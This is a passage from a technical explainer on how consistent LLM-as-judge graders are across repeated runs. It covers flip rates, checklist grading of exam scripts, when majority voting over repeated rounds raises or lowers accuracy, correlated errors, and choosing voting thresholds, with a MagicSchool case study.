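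| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Tasks with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The overall mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the typical task had a much lower rate, because the 28% of tasks with rates above 20% pulled the mean up. A rate can exceed 50% because a tie is a third possible verdict. At 56%, the most common verdict came up in only 44% of the trials. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven tasks, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

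The study's design makes high flip rates likely. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, and when the judges scored each answer separately, the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges may therefore have no stable preference between them. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer would switch winners about half the time, so some of the flips may be due to position bias, which is a systematic error.

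Yorke used a larger judge and 500 prompts, and also found that verdicts changed more often in close cases. A rerun changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties in a separate run, but only about 5% of those with a clear winner. Similar numbers of changes went in each direction, so the overall score moved by only about one point.

Yagubyan also calculated how many trials a majority vote needs to match the verdict of all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time.

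| Tasks | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% (14 tasks) | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more (15 tasks) | 15 | More than 50 |

The figure of 11 trials is an average over stable tasks, which need fewer, and unstable tasks, which need far more. It also relies on the 50-trial verdict being settled, although a split of 26 to 24 could easily go the other way in another 50 trials.

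More importantly, the judge's long-run verdict may be wrong. The paper describes mismatches with it as incorrect outcomes, but no person judged these pairs. Grader B in the earlier example was wrong in nine rounds out of ten. If that is its true error rate, a majority vote over three rounds will match its wrong long-run verdict 97% of the time.

### An examination with 28 checks

Checklist grading can be much more repeatable than this. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on a real mathematics entrance examination for engineering students in Belgium. For each question, the model received an image of the student's handwritten answer and a list of checks worth points. It answered yes or no to each check, and a program added up the points.

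The researchers graded 435 scripts from the geometry paper four times, applying 28 checks worth a total of 40 points to each script. Of the 12,180 decisions on individual checks, 97.07% were the same in all four runs, 2.09% split three to one, and 0.84% split evenly. The mean flip rate is 0.94%, counting a three-to-one split as 25% and an even split as 50%.

Even so, small rates of change add up over 28 checks. If changes on different checks were independent, only 43% of the scripts (0.9707²⁸) would get the same answer to every check in all four runs. In the actual runs, 49.0% received the same total each time. A script's highest and lowest totals differed by 1.06 points on average, and by no more than 2 points for 87% of the scripts.

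This noise is small for most students, but 23 scripts (5.3%) passed in some runs and failed in others. Their scores averaged 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20. An examiner could have a person check scripts within a point or two of the pass mark and accept the model's grades for the rest.

The four runs agreed least often on two checks of an open-ended geometry proof, where the model had to decide whether the student's argument was sufficient. All four gave the same verdict on 88.3% of the scripts for one check and 91.5% for the other. For checks of equations, coordinates or exact numbers, that figure was usually at least 96%.

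### How much credit the checklist deserves

The flip rate was 13.6% in Yagubyan's study and 0.94% in the examination, but the second figure is for single checks, and a whole verdict depends on many of them. A fairer comparison uses the final pass or fail. On 23 of the 435 scripts, one or two of the four runs dissented, so the average flip rate over all the scripts was between 1.3% and 2.6%. That is still far below 13.6%, but the form of grading was only one of the differences between the studies.

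| | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | Handwritten examination |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the grader | Which answer is better? | Does the answer meet this requirement? |
| Material | Pairs chosen to be close | Scripts of every quality |
| Subject | Ten kinds of task, including writing | Geometry |
| Grader | Two small, older models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Runs | 50 | 4 |

The examination shows that a checklist grader can be highly repeatable on real work, but not that the checklist was the reason. A script that scores 35 will pass in every run under almost any method, whereas Yagubyan's pairs were all chosen to be borderline. To isolate the checklist's effect, researchers would need the same model to grade the same responses with and without it.

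The choice of grader alone can produce a difference this large. Ayyagari had four models compare answers directly on the same prompts, ten times each at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 5% and 10%. Haiku was therefore more consistent than the examination's checklist grader, but its comparisons were easier because the rival answers came from an early version of GPT-4, and in many cases one answer was probably much better than the other.

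*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024), an older study, offers somewhat better evidence that the grader's task matters, because it gave the same graders two kinds of task. Three small open models made each judgment 100 times. The study measured consistency with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing that equals 1 when repeated judgments agree perfectly. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 when the models picked the best of five answers at temperatures between 0.25 and 1, and was about 0.99 when they marked answers correct or incorrect against a known answer. The two tasks also used different questions, so this isn't a clean test either, but the gap is in the expected direction.

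At temperature 0, omega was exactly 1 even for the harder task. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty called this "fixed randomness" and warned against mistaking it for reliability. A grader that would answer "no" in 55% of random draws may answer "no" every time at temperature 0, so repeated runs don't show how close the decision was.

A grader's scores can vary even when it has a reference answer and a detailed scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* gave three models the official answers and grading rules for Thai bar examination essays. Each model scored 15 answers three times at temperature 0, with a different random seed each time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude's scores hardly changed, while GPT-5.4 Pro's typically varied by about 0.4 points out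 of 10. Fifteen answers are too few to rank the models, all of which have successors, but evaluators would have to measure this variation to know how stable their own grader is.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar range with checklists. On a set of chemistry answers, Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a requirement, changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of the items. Its average probability for each of those items was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a spot check on different material, Luna, a language model, gave the same judgment both times on 71 of 82 items.

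### Consistent and wrong

A grader with a low flip rate is consistent, but another equally consistent grader may reach different verdicts. Dalerci and colleagues compared the variation within one grader to the variation between graders, using scores from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o mini graded the same output ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When three different models graded the same output, the standard deviation was between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on which quality they were scoring. GPT-4o mini rejected claims unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Each model applied its own standard fairly consistently, so rerunning a single model would not have revealed the disagreement.

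The more consistent of two graders can also be the worse one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models each scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times per answer. Nine people scored the same answers and agreed closely with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
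| Correlation with people's scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama changed its verdict less often, but its scores were further from the human scores. The difference between the two correlations may be chance, since their margins of error overlap, but the difference in distance from the human scores is well outside the margins of error. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, and larger graders would presumably do better on them. But any grader could be consistent and still inaccurate, since one that gave every answer 70 points would have a flip rate of zero.

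Llama's scores were the most repeatable, but on the mathematics questions they had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.026) and differed from them by an average of 36 points.

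## What a majority vote over repeated rounds corrects and what it does not

Much of the variation in a grader's verdicts comes from the random choice of words. An evaluator could try to turn this randomness off, or could keep it, grade each response several times and accept the majority verdict. Voting takes more computation, but it can correct some errors that a fixed output would repeat every time.

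### Why not switch sampling off?

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried both options on SummaC, a collection of summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with their source texts. Three open models, all of which now have successors, graded the summaries in three rounds with sampling on and three with it off. The table shows balanced accuracy and each model's agreement with itself across the three rounds (Krippendorff's alpha).

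| | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, on average | 59.1% | 69.8% | 79.4% |
| Majority of three rounds | 61.4% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Sampling off | 58.4% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| Agreement with itself | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Voting added between 1.2 and 2.5 points, and for the DeepSeek and Qwen models the majority beat the best single round. Switching sampling off lowered performance by at most 0.7 points compared with one ordinary round, which is no more than the usual spread between rounds. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the loss is mainly the missed gain from voting.

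A majority vote over several sampled rounds can improve on a single round at temperature 0 when the grader reasons before giving its verdict. At temperature 0, the grader follows only one line of reasoning, and its verdict may not be the most common one among all the lines it could have written. Sampling several rounds gives a better estimate of the most common verdict. If the grader replies with only "yes" or "no", the vote has no such advantage, because temperature 0 already returns the more probable word, which is the verdict a majority would settle on after enough rounds.

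A fixed output also hides how close the decision was, which is the "fixed randomness" that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warned about. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested how useful this information is by comparing a judge's single most likely verdict with an average of all its possible verdicts, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

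Some evaluators can't set the temperature to 0. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and the providers' interfaces didn't support that setting. The exact temperature may not matter much, since judges' alignment scores in the same study differed by at most 0.6 points across temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

Averaging over samples doesn't always help, either. In a small test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread among the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores correlated at about 0.88 with the true levels at every temperature, so averaging samples from a higher temperature was no better or worse than using temperature 0.

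### The chance that a majority is right

Let q be the probability that one round returns the right verdict on a particular response. A majority of three rounds is right if all three are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to pick the one wrong round, and each has probability q²(1 − q). Adding these up gives

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

For any odd number of rounds k, the same reasoning gives

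P(majority right) = sum of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k rounds are right.

| q | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 0.3 | 30.0% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
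| 0.1 | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Voting raises a grader's chance of judging a response correctly if that chance is already above 50%, and lowers it if it is below. In the earlier blue-sky example, grader A was right about the faulty response in seven rounds out of ten and grader B in one. If those are their true rates, a vote over five rounds raises A's chance of catching the mistake from 70% to 84% and lowers B's from 10% to less than 1%.

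### Each response has its own q

The formula assumes that the rounds are independent. This is reasonable for one response if every round starts fresh, because the rounds then differ only in the random choice of words. But the assumption fails across a set of responses. If a grader gets a response wrong in one round, that response is probably hard for it, so the next round is more likely to be wrong too. An evaluator therefore can't put a grader's average accuracy into the formula.

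Suppose a grader is right with probability 0.95 on 80 of 100 responses and with probability 0.3 on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 82%.

| Rounds | The 80 easier responses | The 20 harder responses | All 100 | Formula with q = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 30.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 83.7% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 16.3% | 83.2% | 95.6% |
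| 9 | 100.0% | 9.9% | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

A majority vote over three rounds raises accuracy by 1.7 points, far less than the 9.4 points predicted from the grader's average accuracy. Accuracy falls with further rounds, and by nine the gain has disappeared. With very many rounds, accuracy approaches 80%, the share of responses on which the grader is right more often than wrong.

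On average, one round correctly judges 76 of the 80 easier responses and six of the 20 harder ones. A majority vote over three rounds corrects most of the four errors on the easier responses, but adding rounds gradually reduces the number of correct verdicts on the harder ones. With more rounds, the evaluator would see steadier verdicts and no sign that accuracy had started to drop.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

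*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported that when models answered questions, more votes improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones, so overall accuracy could rise and then fall. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) analyzed mathematically how accuracy changes with the number of votes for yes-or-no decisions. It also cited a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, became slightly less accurate as the number of votes grew.

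The central formula gives the change in accuracy on one response when an evaluator adds two rounds to an odd number k:

gain = C(k, (k + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((k + 1)/2) × (2q − 1)

Two extra rounds can overturn a majority only if it leads by one vote, which with three rounds means a split of two to one. The probability that the wrong verdict leads and both new rounds are right, overturning it, is 3q(1 − q)² × q². The probability that the right verdict leads and both new rounds are wrong, overturning it, is 3q²(1 − q) × (1 − q)². The first probability minus the second is 3[q(1 − q)]²(2q − 1), which is the formula for k = 3.

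The factor 2q − 1 sets the direction of the effect, which is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below. The factor q(1 − q) sets how quickly the effect fades. It is largest at q = 0.5, so the effect fades most slowly for responses with q near one half. For the 100 responses above, q(1 − q) is 0.0475 on the easier group and 0.21 on the harder group.

| Step | Effect of the easier responses | Effect of the harder responses | Change in accuracy |
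|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 rounds | +3.4 points | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| 3 to 5 rounds | +0.5 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 to 7 rounds | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

As rounds are added, accuracy can rise and then fall, because the verdicts on easier responses improve almost immediately while those on harder ones get worse slowly. Accuracy can also fall first and recover later if a single round is right slightly more than half the time on some responses and far less than half the time on others.

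Liu constructed five sets of items on which a single round is right exactly 75% of the time. The majority formula gives very different results across these sets.

| Items in the set | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 67% always right, 33% with q = 0.25 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| 70% with q = 0.9, 30% with q = 0.4 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
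| 58% always right, 21% with q = 0.6, 21% with q = 0.2 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 49% always right, 51% with q = 0.51 | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 100% |

The accuracy of a single round is therefore a very poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. The accuracy after many rounds can also be misleading. The last set eventually reaches 100%, but only after thousands of rounds, because a grader that is right 51% of the time needs that many for a dependable majority. Liu also proves that an accuracy curve can change direction infinitely often, although real sets of responses are unlikely to produce such a curve.

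If a coin flip decides ties, adding a round to make the number even does not change accuracy. Four rounds, for example, are exactly as accurate as three. If one of the four votes is discarded at random, a three-to-one majority is still a majority, and a two-to-two tie becomes a win for either side with equal probability, just as with the coin flip.

### Voting on single checks

Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fifth of RuVerBench, their set of checks with human labels. Six models decided each check nine times at temperature 1. On the long records of coding agents, balanced accuracy changed as follows, in points relative to a single round:

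| Grader | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

Most of the improvement came within three to five votes, the range Peng and colleagues suggest starting with. GLM-5.1 was a partial exception, gaining almost as much after the fifth vote as before it. On research reports, where single rounds were already more accurate, voting added at most 1.2 points for any model.

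The smaller differences in the table are hard to tell from noise. On coding, the standard deviation of a model's overall score between single runs was 0.25 to 1.08 points, depending on the model. The experiment also had only nine runs, so each check has only one possible nine-vote majority.

GPT-OSS-120B's score rose slightly with three votes and then fell, as in the two-group example. Peng and colleagues sorted its coding checks by how often the nine runs were right. On 80.2% of the checks, most runs were right, and voting brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, most runs were wrong:

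| | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 19.8% of checks that most runs got wrong | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The final zero follows from the method, because the same nine runs were used to form the groups and to vote. A check that most runs got wrong therefore had to lose the nine-way vote. With fresh runs, a few borderline checks would probably switch groups. The 10.5% accuracy of a single vote is more informative. If these checks had been close calls, single runs would have been right nearly half the time, so the low figure shows that GPT-OSS-120B was making the same mistakes repeatedly.

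The 3.6-point fall may still come from just a few checks, because balanced accuracy gives half the weight to the roughly 30 coding checks in this sample that should get a "no".

### When rounds share their errors

A grader's tendency to repeat its mistakes can be expressed as a single number, the correlation ρ (rho) between the results of two rounds on the same item. It is 0 if every item has the same q, so that one round's error says nothing about the next. It is 1 if the grader is always right on some items and always wrong on the others. If p is the grader's average accuracy, then

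ρ = variance of q across items / [p(1 − p)]

For the 100 responses above, the variance of q is 0.0676 and p(1 − p) is 0.1476, so ρ is 0.46.

Yang and colleagues estimated ρ for Qwen3 and MiniMax models that judged each pair of answers several times at temperature 0.7. On LLMBar, a test of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, it was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models. They then used ρ to correct the majority formula. Their correction assumes that q varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with its average and spread chosen to match p and ρ. For three rounds, it simplifies to

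accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

Without the last factor, this is the ordinary formula for three independent rounds. The factor shrinks quickly as ρ grows. For a grader that is right 70% of the time:

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy with 3 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

The corrected formula predicted the accuracy of repeated votes much better. The ordinary formula was off by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. With the correction, the median errors were 0.8 and 0.4 points, and every error was below 2 points.

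For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on LLMBar was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The increase from one vote to five is about eight of the 419 pairs, well within the margin of error. With one vote, the model was also less accurate than guessing, so voting on these pairs mostly made a poor judge's verdicts more repeatable. The one-vote accuracy is the same as the model's accuracy in the main test, which used a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, so the difference in settings may explain part of the increase.

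The corrected formula can't predict that accuracy will change direction as rounds are added, because under a beta distribution extra rounds always help if the average accuracy is above one half and always hurt if it is below. For the two-group example, it gives 83.9% with three rounds, close to the true 83.7%, but 84.5% with five, when the true accuracy has fallen to 83.2%. The formula is good for estimating how small the gain will be, but an evaluator can't use it to tell whether a few more rounds will reverse that gain.

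### What two labeled rounds reveal

An evaluator who has responses with trusted labels can learn a lot from grading each of them twice. In a companion paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026), the method starts by counting how often both rounds are right, both are wrong, or only one is right. For the two-group example, the expected counts are:

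| Result of two rounds | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Both right | 74% |
| One right, one wrong | 16% |
| Both wrong | 10% |

A majority vote over three rounds can change accuracy by at most half the share of responses on which two rounds disagree. That limit is 8 points here, so the vote could not have produced the 9.4-point gain that seemed to follow from the average accuracy.

Another rule shows when a gain is certain. Three rounds must beat one, whatever the individual values of q, if the "one right, one wrong" responses are more than twice as common as the "both wrong" ones. In the example, 16% is less than twice 10%, so the counts don't guarantee a gain. (There is one, but only because of how the harder responses happen to be spread.)

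The exact limits come from a, the accuracy of a single round, and b, the share of responses that both rounds get right:

- Lowest possible accuracy with three rounds: b + 2(a − b)² / (1 − a)
- Highest possible accuracy with three rounds: 3b − 2b² / a

With a = 0.82 and b = 0.74, these give 81.1% and 88.4%. The true value, 83.7%, lies between them.

Liu tried the method with small, now dated models on two yes-or-no tasks, judging whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings with the temperature raised to 2, the counts from two rounds implied that three votes would add at least 0.70 and 0.72 points. The observed gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 0.2 gave different results in only about 0.6% of cases. Even allowing for sampling error, three votes could add no more than 0.46 points there, so there was little reason to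 run them.

A grader can gain more from voting because its single rounds are less accurate. On the duplicate questions, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.2 to 2 increased the five-vote gain from −0.06 to +2.57 points, but it also made single rounds less accurate, so some of the gain only made up for that loss. Voting can also change which grader does better. Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with one vote, and 1.04 points ahead with five. An evaluator who plans to use voting should therefore compare graders after voting.

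The method needs many labels. Liu used between 6,144 and 8,192 items per setting, and with a few hundred, the margin of error could easily be wider than the gain. The method also assumes that the rounds are independent for each item.

### Graders that agree with themselves

Some models grade so consistently that voting over repeated rounds adds almost nothing. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of 12 models reached the usual threshold for reliable scores with a single round, and the other three needed only two. But even the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between two trained human raters on three of four sets of essays, for example 0.85 against 0.63 points on one of them. Adjusting for each model's average harshness or leniency reduced the excess error without eliminating it. More rounds would not have helped because, according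 to the paper, repetition makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Repeated errors do the most harm when they point in the same direction for a whole group, as in this example from outside grading. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since succeeded by newer models) predict how thousands of real survey respondents had voted in three US presidential elections. It was right about 85% of the time for 2020, but in all three elections it underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points. It gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, so a majority vote did not correct the errors.

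Llama 3.1 8B, which Qi and colleagues also tested, was less consistent, giving five identical predictions for only 84% to 90% of respondents. Voting still did not significantly change its largest error for any racial or ethnic group. A grader can be inconsistent on many items and still make its most serious errors on items it grades consistently.

One response to this problem could be to trust only the verdicts on which nearly all rounds agree. Bahuguna (2026) tested that idea in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using models that answered questions. Two small, older models answered 198 hard science questions 64 times each. The majority was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Voting still raised overall accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few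 questions outweighed the many losses.

High agreement was a poor guide to which answers were right. On the questions where the runs agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, lower than on the questions where Llama's runs agreed least. Accepting the most common of eight answers when at least six agreed, and otherwise using all 64, did no better than always using all 64. These questions were far too hard for the models, and grading with a reference answer is easier than answering them. But the result is a reason to test high-agreement verdicts against human labels before trusting them.

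### When there are more than two verdicts

The 50% threshold between helpful and harmful voting applies only to verdicts with two options. With three or more, the right verdict can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other options.

Take the grading prompt with the labels MATCH, PARTIAL, DIFFERENT and NO ANSWER. Suppose the right label for a response is PARTIAL, and the grader returns it in 40% of rounds.

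| The other 60% of rounds | PARTIAL wins with 3 rounds | With very many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All say DIFFERENT | 35.2% | 0% |
| Half say MATCH, half say DIFFERENT | 42.4% | 100% |

The three-round figures assume that a random draw settles three-way ties. A single round is right 40% of the time in both cases, yet extra rounds make the majority verdict less likely to be right in one case and more likely in the other. Liu proves that with three or more options, the chance of a right answer in one round is never enough to predict the result of a vote. A comparison of two answers also has three options if the judge can call a tie. In all these cases, evaluators should record how many votes each option received, because a count of right and wrong rounds doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on one wrong option or spread over several.

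## Choosing the number of rounds, the threshold and what to vote on

Before running extra rounds, an evaluator has to decide whether to vote on each check or on the final verdict, how many rounds must agree before a verdict counts, and when to stop.

### Voting on checks or on verdicts

In the earlier example, ten checks must all pass, and each wrongly fails a correct response 5% of the time at random. One round therefore passes a correct response 59.9% of the time.

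If the evaluator takes a majority of three final verdicts, q is 0.599 in the previous section's formula, 3q² − 2q³, and the response passes 64.6% of the time. If the evaluator votes on each check instead, q is 0.95, so a single check is right with probability 3 × 0.95² − 2 × 0.95³ = 0.99275. All ten checks are right with probability 0.99275¹⁰, or 93.0%.

Voting on the final verdicts and voting on each check use the same three rounds, but the results can differ because random errors usually affect different checks in different rounds. If the first round wrongly fails check 2, the second wrongly fails check 7 and the third fails nothing, the final verdicts are two to one against the response, even though every check has at least two votes in its favor.

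| Number of checks | One round | Vote on the verdict | Vote on each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 87.0% | 96.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 64.6% | 93.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 29.3% | 86.5% |

With 20 checks, a correct response fails most rounds, so voting on the verdict is worse than not voting at all.

Voting on the verdict catches more bad responses than voting on each check. Suppose a response should fail one of the ten checks, and each round detects the flaw 80% of the time. Voting on the verdict rejects the response 95.6% of the time, while voting on each check rejects it 90.3% of the time. But the extra rejections come from other checks failing the response by mistake, and because of such mistakes, voting on the verdict also rejects more than a third of correct responses.

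The gain disappears if the errors are systematic. If each check wrongly fails the same 5% of correct responses in every round, all three methods pass 59.9% of correct responses. No way of counting votes would have fixed the model-written security checklists described earlier, because they required advice that the task never asked for.

Voting on checks needs no extra calls as long as the evaluator saves every answer. It can also reduce the number of calls, because steady checks don't need a vote. If each check has its own call and only two out of ten are noisy, like the two proof checks in the Belgian examination, running the eight steady checks once and the two noisy ones three times takes 8 + 6 = 14 calls instead of 30.

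Occasionally, voting on each check separately passes a response that failed in every round, because it failed a different check each time. That is the right outcome if the failures are random, but one confusing sentence could also have caused several checks to fail, so it is worth having a person read these cases.

### The threshold

A majority is one possible threshold. Suppose each of three rounds independently flags 80% of bad responses and 10% of acceptable ones as failing. All three rounds flag a bad response with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so at least two flag it 89.6% of the time. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives the rates for acceptable responses.

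| Flags needed | Bad responses flagged | Acceptable responses flagged | Share of flags that are right if 1% of responses are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.1% | 83.8% |

The last column is low for most rules because acceptable responses are much more common than bad ones. Among 10,000 responses, 100 are bad and 9,900 are acceptable. The two-flag rule catches about 90 of the bad responses and wrongly flags about 277 of the acceptable ones.

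The best rule depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. Lowering the threshold from three flags to two catches about 38 more bad responses and adds 267 false fails, or seven for each extra catch, so it is worthwhile if a false pass is more than seven times as bad as a false fail. Going from two flags to one catches only about ten more and adds some 2,400 false fails, so a false pass would have to be about 250 times as bad. If a false fail wastes two minutes of a reviewer's time and a false pass causes an hour of repairs, a false pass is 30 times as bad and two flags is the right threshold.

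The ratios also depend on how common bad responses are. If half of all responses were bad, lowering the threshold from three to two would catch 14 more bad responses for each false fail it added, and almost anyone would accept that.

Systematic errors can make the strictest rule far less reliable. Suppose the grader still flags 10% of acceptable responses in an average round, but half of those flags fall on the same 5% of acceptable responses every time. Requiring three flags can't remove these repeated errors, so the share of flags that are right drops from 83.8% to about 9%.

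Studies with human labels show the same trade-off, although they combined different models instead of repeating one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used three inexpensive models to grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, each against a reference solution. Experts had passed 341 of the proofs. Based on the published rates, a majority rule passed about 107 bad proofs and rejected about 30 good ones. Requiring all three models to pass a proof let through about 45 bad proofs and rejected about 76 good ones. Overall accuracy was similar (86.3% for the majority rule and 87.9% for the unanimous rule, within the margin of error), so the choice depends on which mistake matters more.

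Requiring unanimity for a pass, as Grayzel did, makes grading stricter, while requiring it for a fail makes grading more lenient. The better choice depends on the grader's bias and on the consequences of wrong passes and wrong fails. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used 14 models, most of them now outdated, to judge feedback on students' programs. Most of these graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With such lenient graders, rejecting an item when any four of the 14 voted against it worked better than a majority vote. After repairs to the data, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 percentage points with the four-vote rule and 4.8 with a majority. But the four-vote rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the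 best threshold.

### Unanimous fails at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. It runs graders that each look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in distress or giving away answers, and its staff review what the graders flag. Real failures were rare, so false alarms filled the review queue. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flags from six months, it confirmed only 6% of them.

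*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company changed 21 of these graders. Most of them now use three to five rounds and flag a response only if it fails every round, so grading stops as soon as the response passes one. If the rounds give different results, the system records the case but keeps it out of the main queue.

On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). The new graders raised 88, of which 43 were correct (48.9%). The team also wrote 570 responses with severe, unmistakable failures. The new graders flagged all of them, while one of the old graders missed 27% of its share.

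To catch everything under a unanimity rule, the grader must have caught these cases in practically every round. If each round had caught a random 80% of them, five unanimous rounds would have caught only 33%. The result is reassuring about blatant failures, but the grader probably catches borderline ones less reliably.

The unanimity rule was not the main cause of the improvement. The team also chose a grading model for each failure (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which now have successors) and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures count. Five of the 21 graders still run only once. One of these, which looks for language above the student's grade level, went from flagging 11.28% of the test cases to none.

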